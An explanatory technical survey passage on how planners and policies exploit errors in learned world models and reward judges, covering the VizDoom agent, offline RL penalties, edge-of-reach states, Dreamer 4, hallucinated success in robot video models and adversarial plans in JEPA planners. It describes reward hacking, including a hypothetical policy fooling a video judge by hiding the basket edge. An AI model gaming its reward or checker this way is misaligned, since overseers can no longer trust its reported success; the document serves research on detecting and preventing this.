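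The formula is far too pessimistic to use for choosing a horizon. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues evaluated it for the same kind of problem in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Following it would mean ignoring the future completely with fewer than about 50,000 samples of every action in every state, and using the full horizon with more than about 900,000. In their experiments, as in those of Jiang and colleagues, intermediate horizons already worked best with a few dozen short recordings.

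Arumugam and colleagues also proved that the trade-off applies to any restriction on the policies an agent can choose from. A smaller set may exclude the best policy, but it also contains fewer policies that the model can badly misjudge. When they made the agent plan as though it would sometimes act at random, the results closely resembled those from shortening the horizon.

A planner can use different horizons in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly the model's errors accumulate around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. The trolley could then plan far ahead in familiar aisles and only a few steps ahead near the ramp.

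In LeCun's design, the critic estimates all costs after the last predicted step, so planning fewer steps ahead replaces errors in the world model with errors in the critic. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ as well gives both kinds of error less weight and weakens the long-term incentives that Byrnes worries about. But it makes the agent worse at long tasks, which are the main reason to build a planner.

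### Error bounds for JEPA planners

Planners that search for a goal image have a different cost and a different kind of training error. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, link the two. They define the regret of a plan as the probability that the best possible plan reaches the goal observation minus the probability that the chosen plan does. For a plan of $T$ steps, the expected regret is at most

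$$2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{\max_a \mathcal{R}(a)},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(a)$ measures how badly the encoder and predictor capture what follows action $a$, and $c$ depends on how common the goal observations are compared with the starting ones. For more than one step, the proof assumes that each action in each state always has the same result. The loss then grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

The important part of the formula is the maximum over actions. Suppose a robot has 20 actions, and its model has a risk of 0.0001 for 19 of them and 0.25 for the last, which rarely occurs in the recordings. The average risk is about 0.013, which might look acceptable in a training report. But the guarantee uses 0.25. With $c = 1$ and a single step, it limits the regret to 1, which is already the largest possible difference between two probabilities. One poorly learned action makes the guarantee useless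 for the whole planner, because the search can choose that action. Developers usually report average prediction error, but a low average isn't enough for this theorem to give a useful limit.

Cui and colleagues also show that a larger latent state can represent the world more completely but needs more data to learn. In their block-pushing tests, the standard model succeeded 64% of the time at a horizon of 25 steps, 25% at 50 and 7% at 75. The decline is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't measure how much of the failure came from prediction errors, because long tasks are harder even with a perfect model.

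The bound also assumes that matching the goal observation means achieving the goal, so a robot that shows its camera a photograph of a tidy room can have zero regret.

### Robots with continuous states

The exploitability theorem and the safe horizon apply to problems with finitely many states and actions. A JEPA planner works with continuous vectors, and the 2026 paper leaves the continuous case to future work.

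The difference matters in practice because $\delta$ measures how much probability the model misplaces, regardless of distance. If a model predicts that the trolley will stop at exactly 2.200 metres and it stops at 2.201, the prediction and the result don't overlap at all, so $\delta = 1$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is then two steps, the same as for a model that is wrong by many metres. An engineer working on a robot would need a bound based on how far the prediction misses. Lobel and Parr mention earlier work on such bounds, which assumes that similar states lead to similar results.

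Even in finite problems, the planner may never come across the reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they consider their definition arguably too strict because it counts errors in both directions. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes could in theory also solve climate change without earning any extra reward for it, which would be a harmless reversal. A reversal is dangerous when the planner overrates a bad plan, and the selection effect makes a search more likely to find reversals of this kind. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens and how large the gap between predicted and true cost becomes.

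In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of reward hacking meant to capture realistic cases. Their analysis leads them to penalise a policy for visiting states and taking actions much more or less often than a reference policy does. In the trolley example, this would discourage a route over the ramp if the existing routes rarely use it.

The theorems also assume that the model never changes. Replanning after every step doesn't help the trolley in the two-lane warehouse, because the same model makes the same mistake each time. An agent that updates its model could notice that the right lane jams more often than predicted and switch lanes. But the first jam in that warehouse is permanent, so the agent would have to learn about the jams from another trolley's records or from a person.

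## Experiments with policies trained inside a learned model

Reinforcement-learning researchers have measured such gaps for years, because a learned model is a cheap place to train a policy. They record an agent in the real environment, train a world model on the recordings, and train a policy on the model's predictions. Then they run the policy in the real environment and compare its score there with the score the model predicted. (They work with rewards, so a high score is good. The "real" environment is often a video game or a physics simulator.)

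Training a policy is also a search. It tries many small changes to the policy and keeps those that raise the predicted score, whereas a planner compares plans for its current situation. If a change raises the score only because of an error in the model, training still keeps it, and the policy then repeats the resulting behavior without planning.

### The VizDoom agent

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the other side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

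The training data for the model came from 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network assigns probabilities to several possible futures, then picks one according to a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature it almost always picks the likeliest future, and raising the temperature makes it pick others more often. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary search similar to CEM adjusted to make the agent survive as long as possible inside the model.

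In early runs, the search found a policy whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some of the model's games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the policy reached states unlike those in the recordings, and the model's predictions for those states were wrong. The policy could also read the model's internal memory, like a player who can see inside the game engine, and this made such tricks easier to find.

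They then trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random scores 210 in the real game. The policies trained at the two lowest temperatures were almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random in the real game. Someone who had only the middle column would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, which gave the lowest score in the real game.

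Noise helped for two reasons. First, it restored the monsters' fireballs. At a temperature of 0.10, the model never generated a future in which a monster fired, whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy got a perfect score and the search had nothing to learn from. Second, noise made the tricks unreliable, because a series of moves that depends on one exact wrong prediction stops working when the prediction varies. Stepping out of a fireball's path still works in most of the futures the model might generate. At a temperature of 1.30, the model became so unpredictable that the agent learned less, although its scores varied less from game to game.

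The agent that scored 193 had the right objective, since its score was the time it stayed alive. It failed because its moves had no effect on real fireballs.

### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Raising the temperature adds noise to every prediction, including the good ones. Later methods try to identify where the model is unreliable, usually with an **ensemble**, a set of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random parameters. The networks learn to make the same predictions where there are plenty of recordings but can differ where there are few, so disagreement is a sign of unreliable predictions. An ensemble also makes exploitation harder, because if a randomly chosen network predicts each step, a trick has to work on all of them.

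Another remedy is to predict only a few steps at a time. Michael Janner and co-authors introduced the best-known version, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), in 2019. MBPO starts each **rollout**, or sequence of predicted steps, from a state that the agent really visited. It predicts a few steps, and a critic estimates the rewards after the last one. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance at each step of entering a region where the model is unreliable. About 40% of ten-step rollouts will enter it, compared with 99% of 100-step rollouts. MBPO matched the best methods that used no model while needing much less real experience. It also kept collecting real experience during training, so if the policy exploited an error in the model, the new data would help to correct it.

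That correction isn't available in **offline** reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and tries nothing in the real environment until training is over. Developers want offline methods for robots and hospitals, where trial and error can hurt someone. Two methods from 2020 deal with the lack of correction by making the policy cautious. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and co-authors, adds a charge for uncertainty. In terms of costs, the policy minimises

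$$\tilde C(s,a) = C(s,a) + \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the ensemble's uncertainty about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and co-authors, uses a threshold, and ends the rollout as soon as the uncertainty exceeds it.

In the warehouse trolley example, the model predicted a cost of 3 for the ramp, which really cost 6, and correctly predicted 4 for the aisle. Suppose the uncertainty is 2 for the ramp and 0.1 for the aisle. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty raises the predicted costs to 5 for the ramp and 4.1 for the aisle, so the trolley takes the aisle. With $\lambda = 0.4$, they rise only to 3.8 and 4.04, so the trolley still takes the ramp. The method also fails if the networks make the same mistake. If all of them have learned only from dry floors and predict the same grip on the wet ramp, the uncertainty there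 will be small and so will the penalty.

A common test for offline methods is D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that an expert gets about 100. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists results for 12 of these datasets. MOPO averages 70, a policy that imitates the recordings averages 36, and EDAC, a cautious method with no world model, averages 76. So training in a model with an uncertainty penalty can produce a better policy than imitation does, but a world model isn't necessary to beat imitation.

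### When a perfect model makes things worse

If penalties help by protecting the policy from the model's errors, they should be unnecessary when the model has no errors. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which made every prediction correct and every uncertainty penalty zero, and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. MOBILE, the penalty method with the highest scores in their comparison, scored lower than before. The table averages their results over three sets of recordings for each robot and includes RAVL, a method they propose.

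| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

The short rollouts explain this. The critic learns a state's value by adding the reward for the next step to its own estimate of the following state's value. Some states, called **edge-of-reach** states, can be reached only on the last step of a rollout. The critic uses its estimates for these states to learn the values of earlier ones, but no rollout continues from them, so nothing corrects the estimates.

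Suppose the trolley's recordings cover positions from 0 to 10 metres, the trolley moves 1 metre per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. The trolley can reach 15 metres only on the last step, so the critic is never trained on that position. If the critic assigns it a value of 50 when its true value is 0, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other rewards, the position at 14 metres gets 49.5, the one at 13 metres gets about 49, and so on back to the start. The policy therefore learns to drive to 15 metres.

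Several checks support this account. When training with a learned model collapsed, the critic's values grew so large that only predicted rewards of around 100 million could have explained them, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10. In a small two-dimensional world with perfect predictions, supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the problem. RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. These estimates tend to differ for states on which the critics have never trained, so the lowest is usually low enough to keep the policy away from those states.

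These results change the explanation of why penalties worked on D4RL. Uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where most edge-of-reach states also are, so the penalties were probably fixing the critic by accident. Sims and colleagues add that learned models are very accurate on this benchmark, and that both problems may matter elsewhere. Edge-of-reach states can't explain the VizDoom result, because that agent had no critic and played whole games inside its model.

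The policy in the two-dimensional world also failed differently from the VizDoom agent. It ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its reach, which it could also get to in reality because the predictions were correct. This is closer to competently pursuing a goal nobody chose, and it happened because the critic was wrong. In its simplest form, LeCun's critic is less prone to this fault because it learns from recorded costs instead of its own estimates. But its output is still arbitrary for states with no records, and a planner that looks a few steps ahead may reach such states.

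### Dreamer 4

The strongest evidence that a policy can learn safely from a fixed model comes from Minecraft, a game in which finding a diamond requires a long series of tasks, such as cutting wood, making tools and mining iron. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds by practising in the game itself for 100 million steps, so it could keep correcting its model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play the game. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside its world model.

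Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games, making it the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so even a few successes mean that many of the world model's predictions were good enough. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an imitation policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model. Training inside the world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially for harder items.

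Hafner and colleagues tested the model by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier model they tested. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model tended to fill in large structures the player had never built. A policy rewarded for building a wall there would have got most of the wall without placing the blocks.

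Dreamer 4 has several protections against exploitation of its world model. Its rollouts start from recorded situations. Training penalizes the new policy for choosing actions that a frozen copy of the imitation policy would rarely choose. Half of the training sequences showed players succeeding at one of the tasks, but the world model learned to predict the game only from the other half, which was a random sample. If it had learned from both halves, it would have seen too many successes and predicted success too often.

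Whether training inside a learned model improves a policy can depend on how closely the policy must stay to imitation. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) describes policies that start from imitation and may adjust each action within a fixed limit. Training inside the model consistently improved these policies when the limit was moderate, but made them worse than the imitation policy they started from when it was loose.

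According to the theorems about exploitable models, a faulty model nearly always ranks some policies wrongly. Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can still improve a great deal before these errors matter, at least when the recordings are plentiful and the policy stays close to human behavior. It doesn't show what would happen without these conditions.

### Repairing a model with preferences

Keeping a policy close to its recorded data also stops it from finding better behaviour elsewhere. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the world model instead, by asking people which of two predicted events looks more realistic. This doesn't require expert demonstrations, which hardly anyone can give for driving near the point of a crash. It relies on knowledge almost everyone has, such as that solid objects don't pass through walls.

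The question people are asked has to be about realism. Suppose a maze model wrongly lets the agent walk through a wall. If people are asked which of two routes is better at reaching the exit, they may pick the one through the wall because it is shorter, and training on that answer would reinforce the error. They will reject that route if they are asked which one is physically plausible.

The method turns the answers into training data by comparing how likely the model considers each event. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that the model gives to two single-step events, it treats the chance that a person finds the first more realistic as

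$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it, it predicts a 25% chance that the person will prefer stopping. When the person does prefer stopping, training raises this predicted chance. RENEW mostly collects preferences about states where an ensemble's predictions disagree, since a policy is most likely to find exploitable errors there.

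With 1,600 answers, RENEW raised the share of correct predictions in mazes of 100 squares from 87.6% to 97.2%. Asking about randomly chosen states instead raised it to 93.2%. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, but random questions made it worse, probably because the updates overwrote correct predictions.

So far the method has been tested under ideal conditions, with answers from a program with access to the true rules rather than from people, who make mistakes. The main experiments measured prediction errors and did not check whether a policy trained in the repaired model performs better. In a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves from each, an accuracy of 97.2% leaves about 11 wrong predictions, and one false gap in a wall may be enough for a policy to exploit. Preferences are also an inefficient way to teach a model from nothing, since it took about a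 million answers to match what 1,000 recorded moves could teach. People would have trouble noticing subtler errors, such as slightly too much grip on a wet ramp.

### Robot policies trained in generated video

Since 2025 the method has spread to robots that take instructions in words. Their policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers first train them to imitate people, then train them further inside a video world model, which generates the images that the robot's cameras would record. A separate network supplies the reward by classifying whether the generated video shows the robot completing the task.

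*WoVR* (2026), by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, uses **hallucination** to mean a systematic mismatch between what happens in the generated video and in reality. In one example, the video shows a robot grasping an object that the real robot fails to grasp. If training rewards the policy for the grasp in the video, the policy learns a movement that doesn't work. The training curves on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, show a milder form of the pattern in VizDoom. Success inside the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind.

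They took two main steps against this. They started some rollouts close to the moments where the policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp, so that errors had less time to build up. They also paused training once to record the changed policy in the real environment and update the world model with those recordings, so that the model had data on the policy's current behavior. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, a world model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy gave an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 recordings of the changed policy raised this to 82.5%, while adding 1,000 more of the original policy raised it only to 77.5%. Without the rollouts that started near failures, the success rate was 79.7%.

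*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the world model fixed and reduces the reward for video that may be hallucinated. A trained network gives each short clip a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the reward by $1 - \alpha H$. An apparent success with a score of 0.5 then gets a reward of 0.85 if $\alpha = 0.3$, and 0.5 if $\alpha = 1$. This resembles MOPO's uncertainty penalty. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the method raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the model update. A larger $\alpha$ worked better on tasks where the world model hallucinated more.

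Policies from several of these projects have also improved on physical robots.

| Study | Robot | Success after imitation | Success after practice in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka arm, 3 tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Piper arm, 3 tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | G1 humanoid, 2 tasks | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| Sharma and colleagues | WidowX arm, 4 tasks | 28.5% | 67.5% |

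The last row comes from *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which also tested a policy trained in a conventional simulator that programmers had built to resemble the robot's surroundings. That policy averaged 45% on the same four tasks, so practice in the learned model transferred better to the real robot, except at closing a drawer. The G1 result rests on only 40 trials per policy, and the policies differed by five successes. Overall, though, the table shows that errors in today's video models don't cancel out the benefits of practice in them.

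### Measuring hallucinated success

The errors are nevertheless large. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful demonstrations and altered some of the actions, for example by making the gripper hold too weakly or let go too soon. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then gave the same actions to the world model. One model, which predicts a value for each action sequence, gave a value above 0.5 to 80% of 484 sequences that had failed in LIBERO. Its values for successful sequences differed from those for failed ones by an average of only 0.003. If a model predicts success however weakly the gripper holds a cup, training a policy inside that model does not reward a firmer grip.

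An experiment with a physical robot arm compared the last predicted image with photographs of a real success and a real failure. For 27 of 30 failing sequences, the prediction looked more like the success. Training the model on verified failures alongside successes reduced this to 10 of 30. In LIBERO, the same change in training cut the share of failures the model overrated from 80% to an average of 38% over four training runs, although in the run examined most closely the model also wrongly classed more successes as failures. On another group of tasks, the original model overrated only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99% of successes.

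Xu and colleagues altered demonstrations and did not train policies inside the model, so they measured how many errors a policy could exploit but not how many it would find. Another experiment suggests that training moves policies towards such errors. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a separate team from the one behind HaWMPO) tested six world models trained on expert recordings. When the actions differed from an expert's, all six predicted the gripper's movement less accurately and produced more videos with a blurred, broken or missing arm. A policy that is still learning takes many such actions. Adding them to the world models' training data reduced the errors, by about a quarter in one model.

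Hallucinated success also inflates the apparent success rates of weak policies more than those of strong ones. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to an ordinary world model's predictions implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% about 91% of the time. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) similarly found that tasks were easier in both of the models it tested than in reality.

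Other results are more encouraging. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between success in its video model and success on real robots. A developer could use such a model to choose among a few finished policies. Training is a harder test of the model, because it compares far more policies and changes them towards whatever succeeds in the model. A model can also predict the success rate correctly for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven models and found all of them poor at predicting the stage of a task at which a policy would fail, including the one that tracked success rates best.

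### Failed grasps and wrong goals

A policy that exploits one of these models usually fails in reality. The VizDoom agent is hit by a fireball, or a robot closes its gripper beside the banana. Such failures can be serious. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, although nothing in their account suggests that a search had exploited this error. But these policies fail because their predictions are wrong, and their tricks stop working outside the model. They therefore provide little evidence about Byrnes's main worry, an agent that predicts the world well and efficiently pursues a badly written cost.

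The robot experiments are closer to that worry than the VizDoom experiments are, because their reward also comes from a learned network. Sharma and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the generated videos. Suppose the judge accepts any video in which the eggplant hides the edge of the basket. A policy could learn to hold the eggplant in front of the camera, and if the world model predicts the result correctly, the real robot will competently do the same. In a table of success rates, this would appear as another failed attempt. To distinguish it from a missed grasp, someone would have to watch the robot or show the judge a recording of the real attempt.

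*Rollback* (2026) tested the judge and the world model together. After updating the world model with real recordings of the policy, it took eight real episodes in which a robot had failed to extract a block and replayed the robot's actions in the world model, five times each. The judge scored none of the 40 replays as a success, which is a good result for ordinary failures. But 40 replays could easily miss a rare error in the judge, and over a long training run the policy would find that error and be rewarded for it many times, as Byrnes fears with a frozen scorer.

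## Experiments with planners that search in latent space

A planner can exploit its world model without a training run, because it runs a new search for every decision. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often such a search goes wrong. They compare it to a search that fools an image classifier by adjusting a mosaic of coloured blocks until the classifier is 99% sure it shows a tabby cat. Similarly, a plan might have a very low predicted cost and still be worthless.

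The experiments used three world models that anyone can download, all from papers LeCun co-authored. *DINO-WM* (2024) predicts in the latent space of a pretrained image encoder. LeWM (LeWorldModel) learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. JEPA-WM comes from *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), which compared many combinations of model, training objective and planner and built the best one. With each model, the planner minimises the distance between a predicted latent state and the encoding of a goal image.

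### Thirty rounds of search

In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. It plans with the cross-entropy method (CEM), using the settings the planner's developers released. In each of 30 rounds, CEM draws 300 action sequences from bell curves, then refits the curves to the 30 sequences with the lowest cost. Each sequence has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block. Normally the agent carries out only the plan from the last round. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan from every round, resetting the simulator each time.

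On 148 Wall problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30. A longer run of 60 rounds ended at 28%. The predicted cost kept falling during the 30 rounds, so someone monitoring only that cost would have had no reason to stop the search.

The search had a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but for only 58 at the end. It lost its working plans for the other 64, which is 52% of the 122. Tian and colleagues call this percentage the **adversarial rate**. They could compare costs directly for 61 of these 64 problems, and in all 61 the model assigned the failing plan a lower cost than the working one.

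To see how this happens, they carried out 50 of the plans that CEM was comparing in a given round. In round 10, if two plans differed by 1 in predicted cost, their true costs differed by 0.85 on average. By round 20, their true costs differed by only 0.44. The rest was model error, so by then CEM was choosing plans largely for their errors, as one would expect from the optimiser's curse.

The decline was much smaller on the other two main tasks. LeWM's success rate fell from 68% to 64% in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

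### Thirteen combinations

The full test covers two planners and six tasks. The second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), also samples action sequences, but averages them, giving more weight to those with a lower value of the cost function. In Push-T the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, in Reacher it moves an arm with two joints, and in PointMaze it crosses a maze.

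| Task | Planner | World model | Solved problems lost by the last round | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
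| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| Push-T | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| Push-T | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| Push-T | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

DINO-WM has the highest rate in the table and also the two lowest, so a developer can't infer the risk from the type of model. The rate also leaves out problems that no round solved. On Cube, CEM failed 73 of 200 problems, and in 48 of those it had no working plan in any round. Some of the final plans for those 48 may have scored just as well under the model, in which case the rate understates the problem.

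A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a lower adversarial rate either. When Tian and colleagues re-estimated some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, its prediction error on held-out recordings fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

### Wrong labels on Wall

The most dramatic result came from an inconsistency in the training data for Wall. The data contain pictures and the agent's position at each step, but the agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures and only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were far too large.

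Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels made little difference, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

One data error therefore caused much of the fall on Wall, and it would be wrong to expect a search to lose half its good plans in general. But the usual checks didn't reveal the error, since the model's loss on held-out data looked normal. The labels also can't explain LeWM's results on Reacher and Cube, which are different tasks with different data.

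### Why limits and warning scores fall short

Tian and colleagues tried to prevent bad plans that use unusually large actions by clipping every sampled action to the range in the training data. On Wall, success rose from 39% to 52%, but the adversarial rate was still 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been out of range, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. There the search had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, which no limit on single actions can rule out.

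On TwoRoom, clipping reduced the rate of lost plans from 7% to 1%. The success rate also fell, from 77% to 70%, because the search found a working plan for about 71% of the problems instead of 83%.

Another idea is to let the search run and then reject suspicious plans. This requires a score that tends to be higher for failing plans than for working ones. Researchers measure such a score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failing plan above a random working one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

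| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The scores in the first three rows use only the model's prediction, which the search has already optimized for 30 rounds to look like the goal. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image is. The model predicts an ordinary, successful future for a plan that actually leaves the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

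This makes it less likely that a person or program could veto bad plans by reading the predicted states, since here those states showed success. A guardrail cost that scores the same states would also miss such plans.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a fix called the round-trip check, which tests whether each action in a plan matches the change that the model predicts for it. They train a small network on real recordings to infer the agent's action from two successive latent states. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty when they differ from the actions in the plan.

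Suppose the warehouse trolley is 4 metres from its dock and its model has the same fault as the one on Wall. The predicted cost of a plan is the squared distance between the dock and the trolley's predicted stopping point. In the first plan, the trolley moves 8 metres in all, but the model wrongly predicts that it will stop at the dock, so the predicted cost is 0. In the second, it moves 3.5 metres, and the model correctly predicts that it will stop half a metre short, at a cost of 0.25. Without the check, the trolley follows the first plan and drives 4 metres past the dock. With the check, the small network, trained on recordings, estimates that reaching the dock takes 4 metres of movement. The first plan contains 4 metres more than that, so its mismatch is 4² = 16. With a weight of 0.1 on the mismatch, the first plan costs 1.6 and the second still costs 0.25, so the trolley follows the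 second and stops half a metre short of the dock.

In general, the planner minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$, $H$ is the number of blocks, $g$ is the small network, $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are the predicted states before and after block $a_t$, and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the five actions in that block. The planner resets $\lambda$ in every round to keep the two terms in proportion. The check doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably. A working plan beats a bad one as long as the difference in mismatch, times $\lambda$, is larger than the model's mistaken preference for the bad plan.

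The network recovers the sum of the actions because the individual actions can't be recovered. Moves of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 metre take the trolley to the same place as moves of 3, −1, 1, 2 and 0 metres. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sum of a block's actions almost perfectly from the states at the start and end of the block, but its predictions of single actions were no better than always predicting the average.

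This is the main difference from an earlier method that inspired the check. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) reads back every action separately and reports better planning with four world models on six tasks, some of them with soft objects. Tian and colleagues tried individual actions as the target with their own network. The table gives success rates for CEM, first when the agent carries out one complete plan and then when it can replan.

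| Task | CEM alone | Reading back each action | Round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, one plan | 39% | 64% | 76% |
| Cube, one plan | 64% | 71% | 79% |
| TwoRoom, one plan | 77% | 78% | 81% |
| Wall, replanning | 88% | 76% | 89% |
| Cube, replanning | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| TwoRoom, replanning | 85% | 83% | 87% |

The largest gain was for JEPA-WM with MPPI on Wall, where success rose from 56% to 94%. An ensemble that penalises disagreement among five predictors, a method familiar from offline reinforcement learning, reached only 61% on Wall. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time on the tasks where this was measured.

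Planners that rarely lose a solved problem do not improve significantly with the check, and some get worse. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore advise measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would mean carrying out 30 plans for each problem, including the bad ones, and returning everything to its starting place each time.

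The search can also exploit the check, since it is another learned function. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall but held steady on Cube and TwoRoom. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how any method of this kind could fail. A predictor receives the action as an input, so it can leave a trace of that action in the predicted state, in a form that real state changes don't share. A network trained on the model's own predictions would then recover the action perfectly even if the prediction was false. Tian and colleagues train their network on real recordings, which avoids the simplest form of the problem.

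### When more search helps

A longer search does no harm if the model is right about the plans it reaches. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planning failures came from the search or from the model's scoring of plans. They cut a short stretch out of a recorded demonstration and set its last frame as the goal, so they always knew one plan that works. Whenever CEM failed, they computed the predicted cost of the known plan. If the known plan had a lower predicted cost than every plan CEM had tried, the search had missed a solution that the model would have accepted. Otherwise, the model had ranked a bad plan at least as high as a good one.

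On Push-T, 29 of the 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of the 28 with JEPA-WM were failures of search. Adding recorded action sequences from similar situations to CEM's final list raised the number of tasks solved from 62 to 78 out of 96 with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. These results fit the low adversarial rates on Push-T in the round-trip study.

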